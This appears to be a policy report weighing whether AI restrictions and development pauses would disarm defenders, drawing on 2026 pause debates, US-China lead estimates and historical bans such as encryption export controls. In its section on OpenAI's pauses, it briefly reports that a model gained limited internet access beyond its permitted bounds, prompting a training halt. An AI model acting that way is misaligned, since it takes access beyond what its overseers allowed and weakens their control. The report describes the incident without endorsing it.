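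A hospital faces much harder conditions than the defenders in this contest, who knew which machine to protect, had full control of it and could change it at once. A hospital may not have a complete list of its devices. It may need a manufacturer's permission to update a scanner, and has to wait until no patient needs it. Its attacker has more than 15 minutes and can move on to another hospital if the first is too difficult. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that their test didn't cover slow patching in places like hospitals, and suggest adding realistic delays to future tests.

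The stricter results still matter for hospitals. An AI system that fixes a flaw but shuts down patient records could harm a hospital as much as an intruder could. Hospitals patch slowly partly because someone has to test each change first.

### OpenAI's call for a surge in defence

OpenAI's August 2026 open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts that attacks using AI will become far more widespread within months, and urges organisations to use the present "defenders' window" to fix old weaknesses. It asks AI companies to provide access, money and training, and governments to pay for defence where essential services lack staff or funds. Hospitals, water utilities and local governments would get defensive AI and people to help them use it.

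The letter is more realistic than most versions of the disarmament argument because it treats access to a model as only one of the things defenders lack. It asks security companies to measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work, which are much better measures than the number of flaws found. It also accepts that some systems can't be patched without disrupting essential services, and recommends protecting them in other ways, which might mean cutting an old machine off from the internet.

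However, OpenAI sells the models it wants defenders to use, so its forecast of a wave of attacks needs support from people who don't sell them. The letter contains no budget or deadlines, although a month later OpenAI promised $1 billion for frontline defenders. Garrity's complaint about Glasswing also applies to any plan of this kind, because scanning more software without paying more people to check the results moves that work onto maintainers.

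OpenAI recommends using "capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage" and keeping frontier models for the hardest problems. If this is right, a small organisation that loses the newest model can still do most of its security work, which weakens the case against restrictions. Restrictions would mainly hurt specialists looking for flaws that other models miss.

### Biology and fraud

In biology, the later steps take even longer. Moderna finished designing its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after large trials. Factories then had to make the doses and clinics had to give them. A faster design would have saved a few days out of eleven months. A software company, by contrast, can copy a fix to a billion phones at almost no cost.

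This supports Dario Amodei's view that broad access to AI may help attackers more than defenders in biology. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* cites a study that found the balance in biology favours offence. But attackers also face slow steps. Murphy and Stone note that making a new biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, while someone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop.

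The argument that restrictions disarm defenders is weakest in biology. A restriction on biological AI could delay useful research, and public health agencies might want AI to spot outbreaks sooner. But even with a model that could design a pathogen, defenders would still need trials, factories and clinics.

Fraud is different again, because the target is usually a person's trust, which can't be patched like software. A bank can still use AI to catch individual attempts. Anthropic reports one such success with its own model, Mythos Preview, which helped a bank detect and stop a $1.5 million transfer. A criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to set up the transfer.

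The bank had an advantage that did not depend on its model, because it could compare the request with the customer's past transfers, which the criminal probably could not see. A bank can also call the customer back on a known number before sending the money, which works however convincing a deepfake voice or video is. Deepfake detectors offer less lasting protection, because a forger who obtains one can keep adjusting a fake until it passes. Restricting frontier models would probably deprive banks of some useful help, but many of their best defences against fraud would remain.

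### Where losing AI would cost the most

The claim that restrictions disarm defenders is strongest for companies that make widely used software, employ engineers to fix it and can update their customers' machines automatically. When Microsoft or Google loses access to a model that finds serious flaws, some of those flaws probably stay unpatched for longer, which leaves hundreds of millions of people at risk. The claim is also strong when a defender is trying to fix a flaw before a known attacker can exploit it, as Google was with SQLite.

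Open-source software is a harder case because tens of thousands of possible flaws are already waiting for review. Losing the newest model for a few months would hardly change how many flaws maintainers fix in that time. The loss would matter more if the new model were much better at proving which flaws are real, or at picking out the few that attackers are likely to use. A development pause would give maintainers more time to work through the backlog, though attackers could spend that time looking for the same flaws.

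A hospital that is months behind on its software updates needs someone to install them more than it needs an AI model. Restricting a model does that hospital little harm unless its suppliers or security company depend on the model.

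## Would rival states and companies keep going if one of them paused?

Most rivals would probably keep going, at least at first. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down. Within two days President Trump dismissed the idea and China's foreign ministry called it fearmongering. A leader that pauses alone can keep its lead if it resumes before its rivals catch up, but by late 2026 America's lead over China was a matter of months.

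The rivals here are states and companies that can train frontier models, not the criminals who use them. The rivals' actions still matter to defenders because a hostile state with the best models could give them to its hackers, and a company that publishes its model weights makes them available to everyone.

### What a lead is good for

The usual objection to a pause is that it gives up a lead. Scott Alexander called this "burning timeline in a race" in *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten that summarized a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. If America stops for six months and China does not, China gains six months on America. Among companies, the ones that care most about safety are the most likely to stop, so they lose the most ground.

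A lead also makes it easier to be cautious. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that AI companies can reduce risk by monitoring training more closely or by delaying when something looks wrong, but only if they are ahead. In Decker's view, if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. An AI company sponsored the post, though Decker says its views are independent. Amodei made a similar point about countries in an interview with ChinaTalk. He said that if America and China are level at every stage, each has strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and almost nothing restrains either.

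This is the best version of the argument, because even someone who cares only about safety has to answer it. A country that pauses too early may find it too risky to pause later, when the models are more dangerous.

### Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

In the 2023 debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose expected any real pause to cover only some countries, since each has so much to gain from staying out or cheating. Belrose predicted, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that some developers in the pausing countries would secretly train models on computers abroad. The researchers least worried about safety would take jobs with foreign laboratories, perhaps without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead. As they began to catch up, growing political pressure would lead the pausing countries to lift the pause hastily.

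Belrose describes substitution by developers, while earlier sections dealt with substitution by users. Substitution would be easy for a researcher who needs only a laptop and a few rented chips, but training a frontier model takes a vast number of specialised chips. There was some agreement in the debate that a successful pause would require governments to track those chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that did not join, but participants disagreed about whether such a pause was possible. Secrecy is one obstacle. According to Futurism, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

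Belrose also warned of a hardware overhang. Chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends developers can suddenly train much more powerful models for the same money. The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. Belrose assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years, so it would grow 16-fold over ten years but only about 15% over six months (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). On Belrose's own figures, the overhang is a good argument against a ten-year pause but a weak one against a six-month pause.

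One of Belrose's objections to a pause was that it would leave safety researchers stuck with models like GPT-4, which were too simple to teach them much. This objection has become less convincing with time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, and compares studying the dangers of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so researchers would now have plenty to do with extra time.

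### A pause shorter than the lead

Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, describes a "surgical pause", in which the leader uses its lead to work on safety. It pauses just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most advanced models to study, and resumes just before its rivals catch up. If China were two years behind, he writes, the right length would be 1.9999 years. In theory, a leading laboratory could do this without anyone else's agreement.

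The sum is simple. Suppose a rival would need *G* months at its usual pace to reach the leader's present level. The leader stops for *P* months, during which the rival works at a fraction *r* of its usual pace. The lead that remains is

*G* − *rP*.

If the rival carries on as before, *r* is 1 and the leader loses a month of its lead for each month it pauses. *r* is above 1 if the pause attracts money and talent to the rival, as Belrose feared, and below 1 if the rival depends on the leader.

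The best public figures for *G* are estimates of how far open-weight models lag, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In December 2026, Raschka put the lag at 93 days on general tests. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in computer security. In May, Amodei thought China was six to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

| Lead at the start | After a 2-month pause | After a 3-month pause | After a 6-month pause | After a 6-month pause, with rivals at half speed |
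|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (general tests) | 1 month | None | Rivals ahead by 3 months | None |
| 6 months (security, low estimate) | 4 months | 3 months | None | 3 months |
| 12 months (security, high estimate) | 10 months | 9 months | 6 months | 9 months |

A two-month pause would still leave a lead in every row. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would now erase the lead on general tests, even if rivals worked at half speed.

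American and Chinese companies may both have better models than they have released, so the real American lead could be longer or shorter than it appears. A company thinking of pausing alone must also consider its lead over other American companies, which may be smaller than its lead over Chinese ones.

The value of a few months' lead is also unclear. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. That lead might help software companies fix flaws but make little difference to who could win a war.

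The hardest part of a surgical pause is knowing when to start. A laboratory needs to be able to track and forecast how dangerous the next step would be, which Carlsmith (2026) calls risk evaluation in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Without this ability, it might use up a three-month lead by pausing over a model that turned out to be harmless. Alexander acknowledged this problem in 2023, along with the possibility that the leader might misjudge the size of its lead.

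### Amodei's wait between models

Amodei wants to slow AI development without pausing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be built safely.

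Amodei instead proposes a law that would make a company wait after training a significantly more capable model before using it to help develop the next one. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. He wants to prevent a loop in which each model builds a better successor faster than people can check the results. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

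The proposal would take very little from defenders. It limits how a company uses a new model in its own research, but the company could still sell the model, and a bank's security team could use it from the first day. The bank would notice only a longer wait for later models.

Using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a research group, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait itself because the company has to wait again with each new AI model. It isn't much longer because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

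Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also used the project's modelling and got similar results. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Because both estimates rest on the same modelling, neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also says the uncertainty is high.

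A four-month delay might be longer than America's lead. If the lead was still 93 days and only American companies waited, a 126-day delay would put Chinese companies working at their usual pace about a month ahead (126 − 93 = 33 days). With a six-month lead, America would stay about two months ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers this worry by saying America has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, mainly chip controls.

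Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, but Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals would gain far less time than that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85.

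An American pause could provide a year or two of extra time by itself only if America's lead over China were that long, and most of the 2026 estimates put it well below a year. To get that much time, America would have to widen its lead or persuade China to slow down too.

### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project wants America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland argues that an agreement with China is probably necessary because reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead allows. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, the project would have America resume, but as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China by other means.

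This plan addresses the objection that rivals would carry on by setting out what to do if they do. The plan depends heavily on how long the talks last. Going by the table, America could negotiate for about three months before losing its lead on general tests, and governments rarely settle a major arms agreement that quickly. China could also prolong the talks while its companies caught up. American negotiators would therefore need to decide in advance when to give up and have some way of seeing what Chinese laboratories were doing.

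Some people worry instead that a pause would never end. Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that temporary bans have sometimes become permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the risk of a very long stop is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Competition with China makes a permanent American pause even less likely, since each Chinese advance would give American politicians a reason to end it.

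### "Against SURA" and the conditional pause

In the autumn of 2026 Alexander published "Against SURA", an essay opposing a strategy he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Supporters of SURA hold that companies and countries that take the danger seriously should stop regardless of what others do, and that concerned employees should resign. Alexander objects that supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

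Alexander would still prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he expects it to fail and wants to protect a fallback called Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes its steps. The companies that care most about alignment (making AI do what people intend) race to build as large a lead as possible. Just before AI becomes truly dangerous, they agree on a surgical pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies stop now, they will have no lead to use for that pause.

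Vitalik replies that Plan C is in practice the same as a nationalist race to dominate AI, because in both, people who believe they are the good guys speed up so that somebody worse doesn't win. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and that Plan C fails this test. If a Chinese company also considers itself the responsible one, both companies will speed up and neither will gain the lead it meant to use for safety. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree.

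The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks "Against SURA" defeats only a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes a conditional pause, in which a leading company announces that it has stopped training frontier models and perhaps also stopped smaller-scale research into new capabilities. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and offers to adapt the definition later. It moves staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If its competitors don't pause, it resumes training.

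A short hypothetical calculation shows why the condition matters. Let *B* be what a company gains, compared with racing, if its rivals join the pause, and let *C* be what it loses if they don't. If the chance that they join is *p*, pausing is worthwhile on average when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose that *B* and *C* are both 10. The company should then pause only if it thinks its rivals are more likely than not to follow. If it promises to resume after a month and so cuts its possible loss, *C*, to 1, it should pause if it thinks the chance that they will follow is above 1/11, or about 9%.

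This works only if *B* is positive. A company or country that would rather win the race than see everyone stop gains nothing from a mutual pause, so it would not pause however likely the others were to agree. Whether rivals would keep going therefore depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Rivals who think uncontrolled AI threatens everyone have a reason to stop once they trust others to do the same, but those who think the winner will be safe and powerful do not.

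Irving admits that it might be harder to persuade a company to accept a conditional pause than an unconditional one. The company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence about its competitors' intentions whether to resume, and companies don't usually act on evidence like that. If a competitor released a new model six weeks into the pause, for example, an outsider could not easily tell whether it had trained the model before the pause began or had ignored the pause.

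Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause will probably fail and people need to prepare for that. But he doubts that reasonable ways of stopping unilaterally would undermine those preparations. People who leave a lab and raise the alarm might help bring about a global pause and make the remaining companies more careful.

Opponents of SURA have a good case against a company stopping for years with no plan, because the company could lose the race and achieve nothing. Their case is much weaker against a company that stops for a month, invites others to join and then resumes. No leading laboratory had tried this by the time Irving wrote, so any estimate of the chance that rivals would join is a guess.

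### Do the followers depend on the leader?

All these calculations are more favourable to a pause if rivals slow down when the leader does. They might, because a follower can make progress by copying the leader's models, reading its research and buying the same chips.

The clearest evidence of dependence comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this account is right, MiniMax wanted the newest Claude, and a pause at Anthropic would have deprived it of a newer model to distill.

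Anthropic has an interest in blaming its competitors' progress on copying. Vitalik, who sympathises with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, finds it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously. Whether distillation is theft, though, doesn't affect how much a follower needs it. Anthropic's figures show that the companies went to a lot of trouble to get Claude's outputs, but don't measure how much those outputs improved the companies' models. Copying alone would not easily explain how Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat leading American models in blind coding tests in July 2026.

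Distillation would still help a rival for some time after the leader paused, because the leader's last model would remain on sale. The rival could use that model to catch up but would find it much harder to get ahead that way, so its progress would probably slow only as it approached the leader's level. It could also copy newer models from other leading American companies, unless they all paused.

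Followers probably depend less on the leader's published research. They learn from the leader's papers, and sometimes just from seeing that something works. But the leading American companies keep many of their methods secret, and Chinese open-weight developers publish some of theirs, so ideas travel in both directions. Alexander thought in 2023 that a pause would only slightly slow the invention of better training methods.

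Chips are different because the American government can restrict them whether or not American companies pause. A shortage of chips would make it difficult for China to "train faster than ever" while America stopped, which is what the opponent of a pause fears in Astral Codex Ten's imagined debate. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. These restrictions can therefore stop *r* from rising much above 1 during a pause, even if they don't bring it below 1.

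Smugglers get around the controls, however. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. China is also developing its own chips, which Alexander expected to be good enough eventually.

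Amodei wants to tighten the controls and, Mowshowitz reports, backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security bill would require exported chips to have some way of verifying their location, which might expose smuggling. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". If he is right, America could pause for much longer than the table allows without losing its lead. But the controls work slowly, and they would not add much to America's lead if it had to pause this winter.

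### How China and America answered the September call

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He specified that this did not mean halting training. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also spoke in favour of slowing down, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

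Amodei also wrote in the essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he urged America to keep its limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Chinese foreign ministry responded two days later. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by the state-run Global Times, called Amodei's position contradictory because he admits that slowing AI worldwide requires China's cooperation while asking America to hold China back.

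Xiang has a point. The controls give America time to be careful, but they also give China a reason to suspect that talk of safety is a way of keeping it behind. Amodei would reply that China would have no reason to agree to anything if it were level with America. He could be right that pressure makes a deal more attractive, but the same pressure might convince Chinese leaders that they must catch up first. Their public reply in September isn't enough to settle this.

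The reply also doesn't show that China would refuse a mutual pause, because nobody had offered it one. China was responding to a proposal by an American company's chief executive that included restrictions on China, and any government would probably have objected to that. Other signs were friendlier. Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks, and that President Xi Jinping wanted a global framework for governing AI. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House set up with China around the time of Xi's state visit in September. The hotline doesn't limit anyone's AI training, but it shows that the two governments could agree on something about AI safety within weeks of this exchange.

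Chinese scholars also know the case against pausing alone. A Fudan University page summarises Anthropic's June proposal for a coordinated pause, including its warning that a laboratory that stopped by itself would fall behind without making the world safer. That warning gives a Chinese laboratory as much reason to continue as an American one.

The American government was no more willing to slow down. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Each country could therefore cite the other as its reason to continue. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too. He compared the AI race to the nuclear arms race, in which competing nations eventually began to discuss limits.

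### What rivals did while OpenAI paused

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, both times for its own safety reasons and not to invite others to join. On 18 August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. OpenAI explained in November that it had also halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited access to the internet.

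At least one rival kept releasing models. Going by Raschka's figures, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on about 1 September, just as OpenAI's first pause was due to end. On 29 September, during the second pause, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that was the nearest thing to joint restraint. It encouraged measures similar to the outside evaluators Amodei had asked for.

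Chinese developers also gained ground over the period. On Raschka's index, the gap at the release of Moonshot's best model shrank by 31 days between July and November. OpenAI's two pauses, which add up to about 25 days, have little to do with that change, because the November gap is measured from the release of an Anthropic model, which OpenAI's pauses could not have delayed.

The pauses were too short to show much about how rivals respond to restraint. Developers work on a frontier model for months, so anything a rival released in those weeks resulted from earlier decisions. A competitor that wanted to join the September pause would have had 11 days to hear about it, decide whether to believe it and stop its own training. OpenAI probably lost very little time. In Lifland's modelling, a six-week delay to the first and largest stage of a model's training postpones dangerous capabilities by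 only two or three days if other research continues.

To properly test whether rivals would pause too, a company would have to announce its pause in advance, say what would count as joining it, and maintain it long enough for rivals to respond. If the pause had to last three months, the company could lose its whole lead on general tests.

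## What did earlier bans on dual-use tools do?

Earlier bans usually failed once people could copy the tool cheaply, but some temporarily reduced misuse by cutting off a few suppliers. After police seized dozens of websites that sold denial-of-service attacks in December 2022, attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% and returned to their earlier level in about six weeks. Opponents of AI restrictions tend to cite other cases, such as encryption in the 1990s and the Soviet biological weapons programme, which support only parts of their argument.

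### From guns to encryption

Barry Popik's *When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns* traces the slogan to December 1967, when a newspaper in New York State reported that a reader had called to ask where to buy the bumper sticker. Two months later, the slogan appeared on a poster against mandatory gun registration. In *Slogan*, Berson (2013) quotes Jonathan Lighter's view that it became popular after the 1968 assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy, which led to a campaign against cheap handguns.

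A 1985 Christian Science Monitor column, *If this bumper sticker were outlawed, would only outlaws own it?*, raises three objections to the slogan "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns." Police officers would still have guns. Gun-control groups mostly wanted registration, not a complete ban. And the same reasoning would count against any law, including one against murder, because only outlaws would then be murderers.

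The comparison with murder is weak because a gun ban, unlike a law against murder, might disarm people who want to protect themselves. The point about registration applies well to AI because some critics of the 2023 pause letter also attacked a broader ban than anyone had proposed.

Philip Zimmermann adapted the slogan in 1991, when he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. He wrote in *Why I Wrote PGP*, "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." A version of the essay in Living Internet's *Pretty Good Privacy (PGP)* adds that intelligence agencies and big arms and drug traffickers already had good encryption, while ordinary people mostly did not. This is a better argument than the slogan alone because it gives a reason why a ban would not disarm the outlaws.

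The slogan is right that a ban on owning something first affects people who obey the law, including many who want it for protection. But it depends on the assumptions that outlaws have a supply the ban can't reach, that the law makes no exception for defenders, and that defenders need the same tool as attackers. These assumptions are more plausible for some tools than for others. For example, a homeowner may want a gun because burglars have them, but people don't pay for attacks on other websites to protect their own.

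### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, US export law treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tested a billion keys a second could try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes but would need more than two years to try every 56-bit key. In late 1996 the Clinton administration began to allow exports of 56-bit products if the manufacturer submitted a plan to add features for recovering encrypted data.

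The controls applied to exports, so Americans could still use strong encryption at home. Companies that sold software abroad had to comply, but their foreign customers could buy from someone else. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) reports that in 1999, researchers at George Washington University collected information on 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside America. Their report, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), found that development was spreading to more countries. These findings show that substitutes existed, but not that they were as good as American products or that the controls caused foreign companies to make them.

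A single developer needed few resources to get around the export controls on encryption. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) recalls that he sent his encryption program, PGP, to a couple of friends, who put it on the internet. By September 1992, volunteers had helped him produce a much stronger version in ten foreign languages. The government investigated whether he had broken export law by letting PGP spread abroad, and dropped the case in early 1996. He thinks the investigation made PGP more popular.

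Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the National Security Agency (NSA), told Zimmermann in 2004 that the agency had worried most about the program's published source code, because it would show many people how to write strong encryption. If so, the NSA thought in 1991 that few people had this skill and that publishing the code would make it common.

The government also tried to promote the Clipper chip, an encryption device that it could unlock. It announced the chip in 1993 and planned to keep a copy of every chip's key, for use only with legal authority. Using the chip was supposed to be voluntary, but Zimmermann pointed out that the government would eventually have to outlaw other encryption for Clipper to be completely effective, since anyone with something to hide could use another kind instead. Safeguards on closed AI models have a similar weakness when an attacker can download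 a capable model that lacks them.

In January 2000 the government largely gave up the export controls. Zimmermann wrote that it had "essentially [thrown] out the whole export control regime", but the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes controls that remained. The government no longer tried to keep strong encryption from everyone abroad, but it still reviewed products before sale and required reports after export. It also kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to the customers that worried it most: foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern".

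The effect on crime and espionage is hard to judge, because investigators can't easily tell what was in messages they couldn't read. If Zimmermann was right about arms and drug traffickers, the controls did little to hinder them, though he gives no evidence for that claim in his essay. He also believed the controls had weakened American companies' defences against foreign spies and organised crime. This is plausible for companies that had to exchange data with customers abroad.

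Encryption is a good comparison for an open-weight model that is already on the internet, but a poor one for a closed frontier model. One programmer could write PGP and anyone with a computer could run it, while training a frontier model takes far more money and hardware. Encryption is also more clearly defensive than AI. It protects a hospital's records even if the thief uses encryption too, whereas an AI model that finds software flaws can help either the hospital or the thief.

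### The Wassenaar rules on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries to coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", mainly to limit sales of surveillance tools to repressive governments. The controls covered technology for developing such software as well as products for operating it. This was a problem for defenders, because a researcher who reports a serious flaw may have to explain how to exploit it, and an attacker could use the same explanation to write intrusion software.

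Katie Moussouris, who later opposed the order against Fable 5, served on the American expert group that renegotiated the rules. She writes on the website of her company, Luta Security, that the 2013 wording accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defence. A researcher who found a security flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed an export licence before telling the company about it.

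In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published draft rules to put the controls into effect. Security companies and researchers objected that they would need licences for everyday work, including some conversations with colleagues abroad. The department withdrew the draft, and American negotiators asked the other members to change the text. In 2017 the members agreed on exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

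This case fits the slogan better than any other here. Security companies have lawyers and would have waited for their licences, while criminals would have emailed exploits without one. But the harm to American defenders was mostly a prediction. Moussouris writes that the text was "threatening catastrophic delays", and the United States withdrew its draft before they could happen.

The controls may still have hindered some misuse, because a member country's government can refuse a licence to a spyware company based there. The company's customers might then buy from a company elsewhere, so the effect on surveillance could have been small. That effect would be difficult to measure because neither sellers nor buyers publicise their dealings.

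The exemptions are a useful precedent for AI because they depend on what people are doing rather than who they are. An incident responder covered by such an exemption can act without first applying for vetted access. But a government that exempts an activity has to trust people to describe their work honestly, or catch them afterwards if they lie.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it believed OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data it used to train its models. The ban ended later that month after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

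Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the ban halved Italian programmers' output for two working days. That figure covers only releases, meaning finished versions of software published on the code-sharing site GitHub, and only users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On an average day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban reduced that by 1.2 percentage points. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in the same users' other work, or in any work by users who listed no organisation.

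They later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and reaches a different conclusion. It compares Italian users with users in Austria, France and Spain, from Monday to Thursday in the weeks before and after the ban began. Anything that affected all four countries, such as the approach of Easter, should largely cancel out. What remains is an estimate of the ban's effect on the chance that a user did productive work on GitHub on a given day:

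| Users | Average chance of productive work on a given day | Estimated effect of the ban (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 percentage points (−0.9 to +2.1) |
| Less experienced (joined in 2017 or later) | 23.4% | +1.9 points (−0.2 to +4.0) |
| More experienced (joined before 2017) | 22.9% | −0.8 points (−2.9 to +1.3) |

All three intervals include zero, so on this measure the ban had no clear effect. On other measures, less experienced users did more work without ChatGPT, and projects accepted more of what they submitted. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that they could not recognise as wrong. They cite a study in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction. Models have improved so much since 2023 that this result is weak evidence of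 what losing access to one would do today.

Across all users, the chance of closing an "issue", often a reported bug, fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, about a third. This matters to defenders because if AI mostly helps with routine repairs, a ban could slow maintenance without reducing total output. But issues are only one of many things the study measured, and few users close one on any given day.

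Many Italians looked for a way round the ban. Google searches about VPNs, which let users appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a scale of 0 to 100 on the first working day, and by an average of about 21 points over the week. The number of people using hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides where users are, rose by roughly 9%, while use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed. *Beyond Code* (2025) also found that VPN searches rose during the ban and returned to their earlier level when it ended.

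Searches for VPNs don't show how many people used one, and many employers forbid VPNs on their computers. Programmers also had legal substitutes, since the ban did not cover Claude, Google's Bard or the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The studies did not measure crime, so they don't show whether the ban hindered attackers. The shutdown of Fable 5 in 2026 also had little measurable effect on programmers, who again had a close substitute.

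Even so, the ban gave the authority a way to press OpenAI to change how it handled personal data, which was its aim. Users' VPNs did not free OpenAI from the regulator's demands. Judging a restriction only by how many users get round it can miss its effect on the supplier.

### Police action against paid denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, sometimes for only a few dollars a month. Teenagers have used them to disrupt online exams and knock opponents out of games. Operators often describe booters as tools for testing a network's resilience, but most customers use them illegally.

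On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, which took about half of the world's active booters offline. Police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters and warned people who registered that they were breaking the law.

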